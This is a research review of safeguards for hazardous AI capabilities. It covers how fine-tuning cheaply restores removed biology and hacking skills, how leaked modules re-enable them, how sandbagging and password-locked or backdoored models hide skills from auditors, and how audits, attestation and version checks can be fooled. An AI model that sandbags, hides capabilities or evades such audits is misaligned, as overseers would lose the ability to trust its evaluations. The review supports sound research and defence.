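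The best-known result for REX also comes from ordinary text. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers. With REX, the model's score on hazardous biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU, the strongest of nine unlearning methods in this setting, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

The 42.8% figure applies only to fine-tuning by the developer, who attaches the new experts for training and then removes them. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the cleaned-up model without them, on the same data, its score rose to 63.0%.

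The table shows percentage scores on hazardous questions. The last column is for models that had the clean-up but no new experts.

| Model and subject | Original | REX before fine-tuning | After, experts attached during training | After, experts absent | After, clean-up only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 78.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 81.0 |
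| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5, hacking | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| Intern-S2, hacking | 58.9 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 44.7 |
| Gemma 4, hacking | 50.8 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 37.6 |

With the expert modules absent, ordinary fine-tuning restored between half and two thirds of the lost biology score and a little over a quarter of the lost hacking score. Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data, so the models probably weren't learning much new biology. More likely, further training of any kind tends to undo the clean-up's scrambling. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had no scrambled knowledge for ordinary text to restore.

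Jin and colleagues report no test of deliberately retraining a REX model on hazardous text. In their results, REX survives routine training better than unlearning does, but how long it would hold against someone trying to reverse it is unknown. It would probably not hold for long, given how much of the disabled skill returns after training on unrelated text.

### Training a model to resist retraining

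Some developers have tried to make the weights hard to fine-tune. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the simulated attack makes little progress. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR, citing the large amount of computing it needs and two later studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated skills. The basic difficulty is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, and the attacker, who moves second, can choose different data or settings or train for longer.

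O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text. Earlier work had found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant of the methods applied after pretraining. It worked as well as filtering against ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective.

Circuit breaking helps stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, which filtering its training data can't do. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the abstract of a biology paper. Models trained only on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the abstract, but models that also had circuit breaking did not. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

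O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, expecting that an attacker would have to correct their errors before teaching the models anything true. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with mistakes and mixed these versions into the last part of pretraining. The models became slightly slower to learn the real material, but the false papers often raised their scores on hazardous biology questions. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

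### Viruses left out of biological models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from its training data. Developers usually publish the weights of these biological models, so anyone can fine-tune them.

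Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had excluded from its training data, and some of its dual-use capabilities improved. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuned genome models can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, such as when they generalise from one species to others in the same genus. It also reports that a filtered model's internal representations may already contain signals relevant to misuse, which a simple statistical tool can extract without fine-tuning.

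These results don't show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) had unfiltered models for comparison, because they pretrained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins.

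Filtering made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out of the original training data. Models of every size caught up with their unfiltered counterparts using at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion they had originally trained on. Restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and cost $47 to $79.

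These tests measure how well a model makes predictions about viruses, not how much it would help someone make one. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their models are relatively weak on viral proteins. Still, their experiment is the cleanest evidence available that fine-tuning can fully reverse data filtering, at least in models of this kind.

Their results are also somewhat encouraging. When they left out only some virus families, performance fell mostly on those families, and the models didn't compensate with what they had learned about the others. A model that can't get data on a virus family apparently stays fairly bad at it.

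### A few hours on one chip

The computing cost of fine-tuning is easy to estimate. In the forward pass, a model does about two operations for each active parameter and each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which makes six in all:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Qwen3.5 has 35 billion parameters, but as a mixture of experts it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Fine-tuning it on 250 million tokens, as Jin and colleagues did, therefore takes

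6 × 3 billion × 250 million = 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

A modern AI chip might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that speed the job would take 11,250 seconds, a little over three hours, and cost about $13 at $4 an hour. The full model is too big to fine-tune this way on a single chip, so the job would run on several chips for less time and cost somewhat more.

The next table applies the same formula and speed to the other experiments. For the protein model, it uses the number of operations that Maiwald and colleagues calculated.

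| Experiment | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip | How much of the skill came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, biology | 0.25 billion | 184 million, half of them biology | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 12 minutes | All of it, judged by loss |
| GRAM, one subject | 0.8 billion | Up to 100 million (half a million, reused) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes | About as much as in a filtered model |
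| REX on Qwen3.5, experts absent | 3 billion | 250 million of ordinary text | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 hours | 60% of the lost biology score |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours | Disputed |
| Largest protein model | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion | 1.4–2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10–17 hours | All of it |

Two groups describe the *Deep Ignorance* result differently. O'Brien and colleagues say that their filtered models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues say that roughly the same number of steps restores the lost performance, and they estimate that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. Outlasting earlier safeguards by a factor of ten is a real technical advance, but on either reading the safeguard is still cheap to reverse.

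Larger models take more computation to retrain. Among the protein models, recovering the disabled skill took at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million parameters and at least 14 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the computation required could become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger models.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to relearn medicine. This seems to contradict Maiwald and colleagues' result, but the two may be compatible. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training data. A smaller share of that larger training total could still be more compute.

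Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and relearning a subject takes 10 billion tokens, far more than in any of these tests. The formula gives 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 4,200 hours on one chip, which would cost about $17,000. Many hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a small company or a well-funded group could.

### Compute, expertise and data

Computing power is therefore a weak barrier for models of the sizes tested so far. The need for expertise is a stronger one today, because many people who might misuse a model don't know how to fine-tune it, and a badly run attempt can ruin the model or teach it nothing. But this barrier is weakening as AI systems take over more programming work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards from biological models as one way language models could raise the risk. An online essay,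 *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once an attacker has an AI agent to do the engineering, tamper resistance mostly just raises the attacker's costs.

Only one person needs the expertise to retrain an open model. If that person publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

The remaining barrier, data, seems to be the most important one in the experiments. Half a million tokens restored little of a GRAM model's missing skill even after 200 passes, while tens of millions fully restored a smaller model's biology skill. The two attacks took similar computing time and differed mainly in how much relevant text the attackers had. At the same assumed speed, training GRAM's 800-million-parameter model once on all 40 million tokens of its virology data would take about eight minutes.

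Published cost estimates mostly assume that the attacker already has the data. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing suitable sequences, which they consider reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of papers that experts had assembled for research on WMDP, which researchers must apply to access. An attacker without that collection would have to work out which papers matter, and might well need the knowledge that the model lacks to do so.

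This protection is probably strongest where the key results are unpublished or hard to recognise, and weakest for programming and software security, where useful examples are common. Data can also be easier to control than weights, since a few databases may hold most of it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that restricting access to data on particular families of viruses would mainly affect what models can do with those families. Restricting data that is already public would do much less, because people have copies.

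### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

A customer who fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers faces more obstacles than someone who has the weights. The provider can read the uploaded data, and would likely notice 92 million tokens of pathogen biology. It can also limit the amount of data, test the fine-tuned model before serving it, and keep the hazardous module off throughout.

Screening the uploads isn't enough. *Virus* (2025) found that automatic moderation catches most harmful training examples, but that an attacker can disguise data to get past it. In the REX results, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data restored much of the biology score, so a provider that relied on unlearning could bring a skill back for a customer who had no interest in it. A core that never learned the skill doesn't have this weakness, judging by the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

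A provider could also copy Jin and colleagues' post-training method by attaching the removed experts while the customer's fine-tuning job runs, so that those experts absorb any hazardous material in the data, and detaching them before the customer uses the model. Jin and colleagues didn't test this against a malicious customer, who might design data to teach biology to the original experts instead.

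### Releasing the core to the public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, these safeguards disappear and the developer can't recall the copies. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before release. The public model would then be about as weak in virology as one trained on filtered data, and an ordinary user who downloaded it wouldn't get expert help with the subject.

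The same release would do much less to stop a person who has the relevant papers and a few hundred dollars. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. GovAI similarly says filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't stop them.

A delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to prepare, and because an attacker who has to assemble data and run a training job may make mistakes or attract attention. But how long it lasts depends on the most capable person who wants to publish a retrained copy, so a test with an average attacker will tend to overestimate the delay.

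### If the module leaks

A leaked module would remove even the need for data, because anyone with a public copy of the matching core could simply attach it.

In the REX experiments, after post-training, the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on hazardous biology and the version for authorised users scored 81.7%. The two versions differ only in the new experts and the router's numbers for them, so anyone who obtained those parts could rebuild the authorised version exactly.

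An employee could also easily steal the missing parts, which are small enough to fit on a memory stick. In GRAM's 5-billion-parameter model, each module has about 350 million parameters, which would take up roughly 700 megabytes. REX adds eight experts to the 256 in each layer of Qwen3.5, which comes to at most about 1.1 billion parameters, or about 2 gigabytes.

Slightly changing the core after a module leaks might not stop the module from working. REX's clean-up changes the core, but it lowered Qwen3.5's biology score with the experts attached only from 81.8% to 80.8%, and Gemma 4's from 76.2% to 71.0%. Intern-S2's score fell further, from 79.4% to 61.9%, but the experts still restored much of the skill. A leaked module would probably work, at least partly, in many of the modified versions of a public model that people share.

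A module probably wouldn't work in a core from a separate pretraining run, because it is fitted to the core it trained with. FlexOlmo's experts, for instance, combined much less well when they had trained without a shared frozen model. A developer could therefore protect its next model by training a new core and new modules, but every public copy of the old core would stay exposed.

A developer that serves the full model to vetted users therefore has a reason not to publish the core. Once the core is public, a thief needs only the module, a file of a few gigabytes that the developer must keep secret for as long as anyone still uses the model. If the core stays private, the thief has to steal that too, and it is much larger and easier to guard.

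## Can tests show that a skill is really gone?

A developer that deletes a virology module and publishes the rest of the model is claiming that this copy can't do advanced virology, even when someone tries hard to make it. One good demonstration of the skill would disprove that claim, but testing can't prove it, because an auditor can't try every way of bringing the skill out.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself, so it could ask the model to translate French like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. This definition leaves out skills that appear only after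 fine-tuning, so it suits a hosted model better than one whose weights are public.

A low test score shows only that the model didn't exhibit the skill. The model may still have the ability but be underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. It could also happen by accident, for instance if shallow unlearning leaves the knowledge in place. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that underperformance in testing could lead to wrong safety assessments and policy decisions.

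The test may also measure the wrong thing. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* cites audits in which models with low scores on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP often showed the hazardous skill again after jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt or light fine-tuning. A score far below chance can even be evidence of knowledge. Guessing would get 25% on questions with four options, so a model that gets 5% must recognise many of the right answers.

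A test may also miss a skill because the examiner prompts the model badly. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated.

### Models with a known hidden skill

If an audit finds nothing, either the skill is absent or the audit was too weak to find it. To measure how well an audit method works, researchers need to test it on models they know have a hidden skill.

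Greenblatt and colleagues built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a secret password. They fine-tuned a strong model on examples that showed good answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. The researchers can then try to recover the skill without the password, and they know how much there is to recover because they can measure the model's performance with it.

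### Prompting

Prompting needs the least access, since the auditor only has to send requests and read the answers. If any reasonable prompt brings out the skill, it isn't gone, but failed attempts show only that those particular prompts don't work.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows that failing to find a skill can be weak evidence that it is gone. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming. The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models, but had a small, trustworthy model for comparison. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal states. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the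 models.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without fine-tuning | Verdict with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking exercises | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Normal, but overused double negatives | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Normal, but sometimes switched languages | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
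| Yew | A copy of the small comparison model, padded with layers that do nothing | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

The blue team got one model right without fine-tuning and two with it, while guessing by coin toss would get two or three right. After the first phase, the team reported that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

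The blue team had expected a good prompt to raise the scores of sandbagging models much more than those of normal ones. But its prompts, which included Bible verses, helped some of the normal models more than they helped Cedar. Oak's trigger shows how hard it can be to find the right prompt. Oak did hacking exercises to its full ability if its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces, and did worse if they were indented by the usual four.

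In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and didn't accuse any normal model. The red team had trained the sandbagging models on answers from a model told to underperform, and some of their mistakes were obviously deliberate.

None of the models in the main game had truly lost a skill. The rules required each normal model to score within five percentage points of the model it came from, because the organisers could not reliably verify that a weaker model had really lost the ability. An auditor faces the same problem when checking whether deleting a module has removed a skill.

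### Fine-tuning on a fixed budget

An auditor who can fine-tune the model can train it on a small amount of relevant material and test it again. When Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on password-locked models, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

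When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model became better than that model but often stayed far below its own full ability, however many demonstrations it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking skills, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. An auditor may also lack good demonstrations of any skill that few people have.

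An auditor who can recognise good answers but can't write them can use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the hidden skill in coding but did poorly in mathematics, because the locked model imitated such a weak mathematician that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

These locks may have been unusually easy to break, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning a finished model. In a toy task with very small models, a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to break, though still few demonstrations.

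In the auditing game, training on one demonstration of a task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging. Some normal models also improved, and Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

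A rise in the score therefore doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. But if one demonstration is enough to produce a dangerous skill in a model with public weights, the claim that the skill is out of reach is false, whether the training uncovered the skill or taught it.

The training has to match the skill being tested. Training a model on tasks where it wasn't underperforming generally didn't restore its performance on tasks where it was, and neither did training it to stop refusing requests. An auditor who fine-tunes a model on chemistry could easily miss hidden virology skills.

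If the model's score stays low after retraining, the result holds only for the amount and kind of training the auditor tried. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a test model whose skill stayed hidden through prompting and light fine-tuning but returned after longer training. The same limit applies to the relearning tests of GRAM, in which Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small sample of text.

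### Reading and editing internal states

With access to a model's activations, an auditor can look for knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers. The usual tool is a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict something from the activations, such as the right answer to a question. If a probe can pick out the right answers when the model answers incorrectly, the knowledge is probably still there. If it can't, the knowledge may be gone, or the probe may be too weak to find it.

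Vanagas and colleagues used probes to find out whether their rank-gating profiles removed knowledge or only kept it out of the answers. They measured how much each profile lowered the model's score and the probe's score, and called the difference between the two drops the masking gap. For comparison, they shuffled the unrestricted model's answer letters after it had finished computing, which ruins the answers but leaves all the knowledge in place. On held-out questions, the biology profile's gap was 13% of the shuffled model's gap, and the chemistry profile's was 7%. They conclude that the profiles mostly removed knowledge.

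That conclusion covers only the few percentage points the profiles took away, because the model could still answer most of the biology questions it had answered before. The chemistry probe was also poor. With nothing restricted, it got 34.3% of the questions right while the model got 47.8%, so the probe missed knowledge that the model was using.

They had also hoped to detect masking from answers alone. They predicted that a profile that only masked a skill would lose some of its effect when combined with another restriction. On the questions used to choose the profiles, the correlation between the masking gap and the lost effect was 0.88. On held-out questions, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant, so they reported that the method had failed.

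Other probes look for signs of deception. In the auditing game, these probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the scores. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they failed on Oak. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

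An auditor can also change the model's internal workings and see whether the skill comes back. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding small random changes to the weights raised the scores of sandbagging models, including password-locked ones. This is surprising because such changes should normally make a model worse. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on their models after the game, it sometimes worked but was unreliable and needed a lot of computing power.

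More precise edits have done better. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) compared the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when they answered honestly and when they sandbagged. They then reset the main difference between the two states to its honest value at a single layer. This restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. The same edit worked across different questions, so it can't have supplied the answers. A successful edit is therefore better evidence of a hidden skill than a gain from fine-tuning, which may have taught the model something new.

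When an edit fails to bring out a skill, that is weak evidence that the skill is absent. The single-layer edit failed completely on one kind of lock, which changes the model's internal state across many layers, but a second method opened it. Tan and colleagues also knew how to make each model answer honestly, and they used this to find the difference to reset. An auditor who doesn't know what triggers a lock may have no honest answers to compare with.

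Taylor and Bloom caution in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that results from locked models may not carry over to models that decide for themselves to underperform. Such a model might reveal its intent in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. It might also resist attempts to bring the skill out, which a simple lock doesn't do.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

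The most informative comparison is with a model trained the same way but without the hazardous text. Its score shows what to expect if the skill was never there. Without that baseline, even a score equal to guessing is hard to interpret.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, demonstrated this with a common test of whether a model has forgotten particular documents. They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 documents, then marked 200 of them for deletion. The test compares how well the model predicts the deleted documents with how well it predicts documents it never trained on. Its result, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted document scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. If the model treats both kinds alike, the AUC is 0.5, and auditors usually take that value as a sign that the model has forgotten the deleted documents.

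Gulati and Wunder then ran the test on models they had fine-tuned again from the start without the 200 documents. The AUC should have been about 0.5, because there was nothing to delete, but it was 0.257 for one combination of model and documents and 0.122 for another. In the first case, the unseen documents seem to have been a poor match for the deleted ones. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen documents with unused ones from the same pool, the AUC rose to 0.523. A perfect deletion would therefore have failed the original test, and poor matching could just as easily let an unsuccessful deletion pass.

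They also checked three unlearning methods, in the only setting where they had both tried these methods and found that the test worked properly on the retrained models. To pass, a model had to have an AUC near 0.5, change its predictions mainly on the deleted documents, and remain about as good at predicting other text. No version of any method passed. Some models had an AUC near 0.5 only because unlearning had badly damaged them overall.

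These experiments were about deleting documents from fine-tuning, and deleting a whole skill from pretraining may work differently. But an auditor of a deleted module can apply the same principle by giving every test to a filtered model too. If the model with the deleted module does better than the filtered one, before or after fine-tuning, some of the skill is probably left. If the two do equally well, the deletion worked about as well as leaving out the data, but the model may still be dangerous because a filtered model can have some of the skill.

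This comparison requires another pretraining run, an expense that modules were meant to avoid. Gulati and Wunder point out that an evaluator needs filtered models only to validate the test, not for every deletion. A developer could perhaps train filtered models at a few smaller sizes and check that the modular ones keep matching them as size increases. Roland and colleagues did this up to 5 billion parameters, but the model for release would still be larger than any tested this way.

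### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these methods can miss a skill that someone has hidden on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases every practical test must miss it. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone who knows its secret get a loan by slightly changing details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

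The backdoor can use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier behaves normally unless the small details of the input contain a valid signature. To find even one input that triggers the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature, and cryptographers believe nobody can do this in a practical amount of time. Seeing some applications that used the backdoor wouldn't help the bank construct another.

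This result applies to any classifier, but only if the tester can't look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer. Even a tester who has all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored model of either kind from a clean one. The trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved the same for the large transformers behind today's chatbots.

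If an auditor compares the files and sees that the virology module's parameters are missing from the public copy, the theorems give no reason to doubt that finding. Missing parameters can't contribute to an answer, and no secret input can restore them. A backdoor can only release a skill that the remaining weights contain, and a body of virology knowledge takes up far more space in the weights than a rule that changes a loan decision.

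But the auditor can't conclude from this that the core lacks the skill. A dishonest developer could train the core on virology too, teach it to use that knowledge only in response to a secret trigger, and then delete the module in front of the auditor. Testing with prompts can't rule this out. Fine-tuning on virology might expose the knowledge, as it did in the password-locked models, but the theorems don't guarantee that it would. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training.

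If the developer is honest, the worry is that knowledge was left in the core by accident. Nobody has tried to hide it, so the ordinary tests have a much better chance of finding it.

To guard against a dishonest developer, an auditor would need evidence of how the developer trained the core. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a trainer could prove that it ran an agreed procedure correctly. The procedure's random numbers would have to come from the auditor or from a process neither side controls, since tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof would also take considerably more computing than the training itself. The auditor would still need a separate way to confirm that users are getting the model it examined.

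### What 300 failures prove

Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer out of a model, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 failures in a row less than 5% of the time, and the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper bound is

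1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 1% may still be too high. Someone who can keep trying has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts, and can expect about ten in 1,000. How much this helps depends on whether the person can recognise a success. A hacker can run the code and see whether it works, but a would-be weapon-maker may not be able to tell which of a hundred protocols is correct.

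The attempts also have to be independent. If an auditor runs three prompts 100 times each and every run fails, that gives 300 results, but if a prompt either works nearly every time or hardly ever, they count as only about three attempts. The upper bound on the success rate is then 63% rather than 1%. Fine-tuning audits also produce few independent attempts, because each training run is expensive. Ten failed runs are still consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

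Multiple-choice tests need a different calculation, since a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the answers right by guessing among four options. On 300 questions, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, which narrows the margin to about 2.4 points.

Above all, the bound applies only to the kind of attempt the auditor made. An auditor who makes three hundred requests in plain English learns nothing about how the model responds to requests in cipher, or how it behaves after fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about the bank, whose random checks would miss misbehaviour on rare inputs. If a model unlocks a skill only when the prompt contains ten specific random tokens, an auditor could make three million ordinary requests without ever including those tokens, and report a success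 rate below one in a million.

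## Can an outsider confirm which version is being served?

An audit covers only the copy of the model that the auditor examined. Its findings apply to the service users receive only if the configuration that passed is the one answering them now and remains in use.

Providers don't always know which version they are serving. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks, even though it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of commercial endpoints (the addresses where customers' software sends requests).

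Most research on this problem concerns model substitution, in which a provider charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. A substitute usually has different weights throughout, so its answers differ somewhat on every subject. The full and restricted versions of a modular model share most of their weights, or all of them in the gated models of Vanagas and colleagues, so their answers to a question about tax law should be almost identical. Software can also turn a module on for a single request and then off again.

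### Publishing a fingerprint

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same code. A provider can easily publish hashes of the core, each module and the serving software.

A plain hash of the table of capability profiles could reveal its contents, because the table may be so simple that an outsider could guess what it says, hash each guess and see which one matches. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the hash. The provider can later reveal the table and the number to an auditor, but can't substitute a different table.

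A fingerprint, or hash, of the audited model's weights stops a provider from later claiming that a different file passed the audit. But it doesn't show which file is running, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a hash of the weights is weak evidence that a model is trustworthy.

The provider also has to publish the commitment before it sees the test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that scored over 99% on an audit's data and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. They chose the training data to suit the audit, so if they had then committed to the rigged model, the audit would have certified it. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this. They propose testing the committed model on data independent of both the model and its training.

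### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software and weights are running, called an attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that connects an audit to the answers users receive:

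1. The provider and the auditor send the encrypted model and the encrypted test to a sealed environment, so neither party sees the other's material.
2. The environment runs the test. It then signs a statement containing the hashes of the model and the test, together with the result, and a public log stores the statement.
3. To serve users, another sealed environment loads the model and refuses to start if its hash doesn't match the log.
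4. Each answer comes with a signed receipt that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply.

A modular model's receipt would also need to include the capability profile. The hardware measures the software when it starts, but a mask can change with every request. The measured software would therefore have to check the account's licence itself, set the mask accordingly and record the setting.

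The prototype was slow, at about two tokens a second, because it ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors. It cost about twice as much as the same setup without the sealed environment. Newer AI chips have their own secure mode, which adds much less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of throughput in this mode on four chips and 3% on eight. With poorly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. The study comes from Confidential.ai. It doesn't include the overhead of attestation itself, so the overhead of signing a receipt for every answer is still unknown.

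The regulator also has to trust the hardware, which is harder when the provider owns the machines. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can run an AI model outside the sealed environment and still produce valid attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a provider has. *PAL*M* (2026), another attestation system for large models, explicitly excludes physical attacks from the threats it defends against. Attestation is therefore good evidence that no mistake or remote intruder has changed which version is served, but weaker evidence that a dishonest provider hasn't, unless someone else guards the machines.

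### Comparing answers from outside

Outsiders can also send prompts and compare the answers with those of a reference model, without the provider's cooperation. But small changes to a model are hard to detect from text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance.

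Occasional substitution is also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues found that a test comparing the overall distribution of answers stopped working when the provider used a compressed model for a fifth of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words). It reports that rival tests, adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate settings, could not detect a substitute used for 10% of 200 requests.

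Log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, are much more informative. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of other methods. It could monitor a service continuously, but it shows only that something has changed. It also needs log probabilities, which many providers withhold. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI returned scores for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

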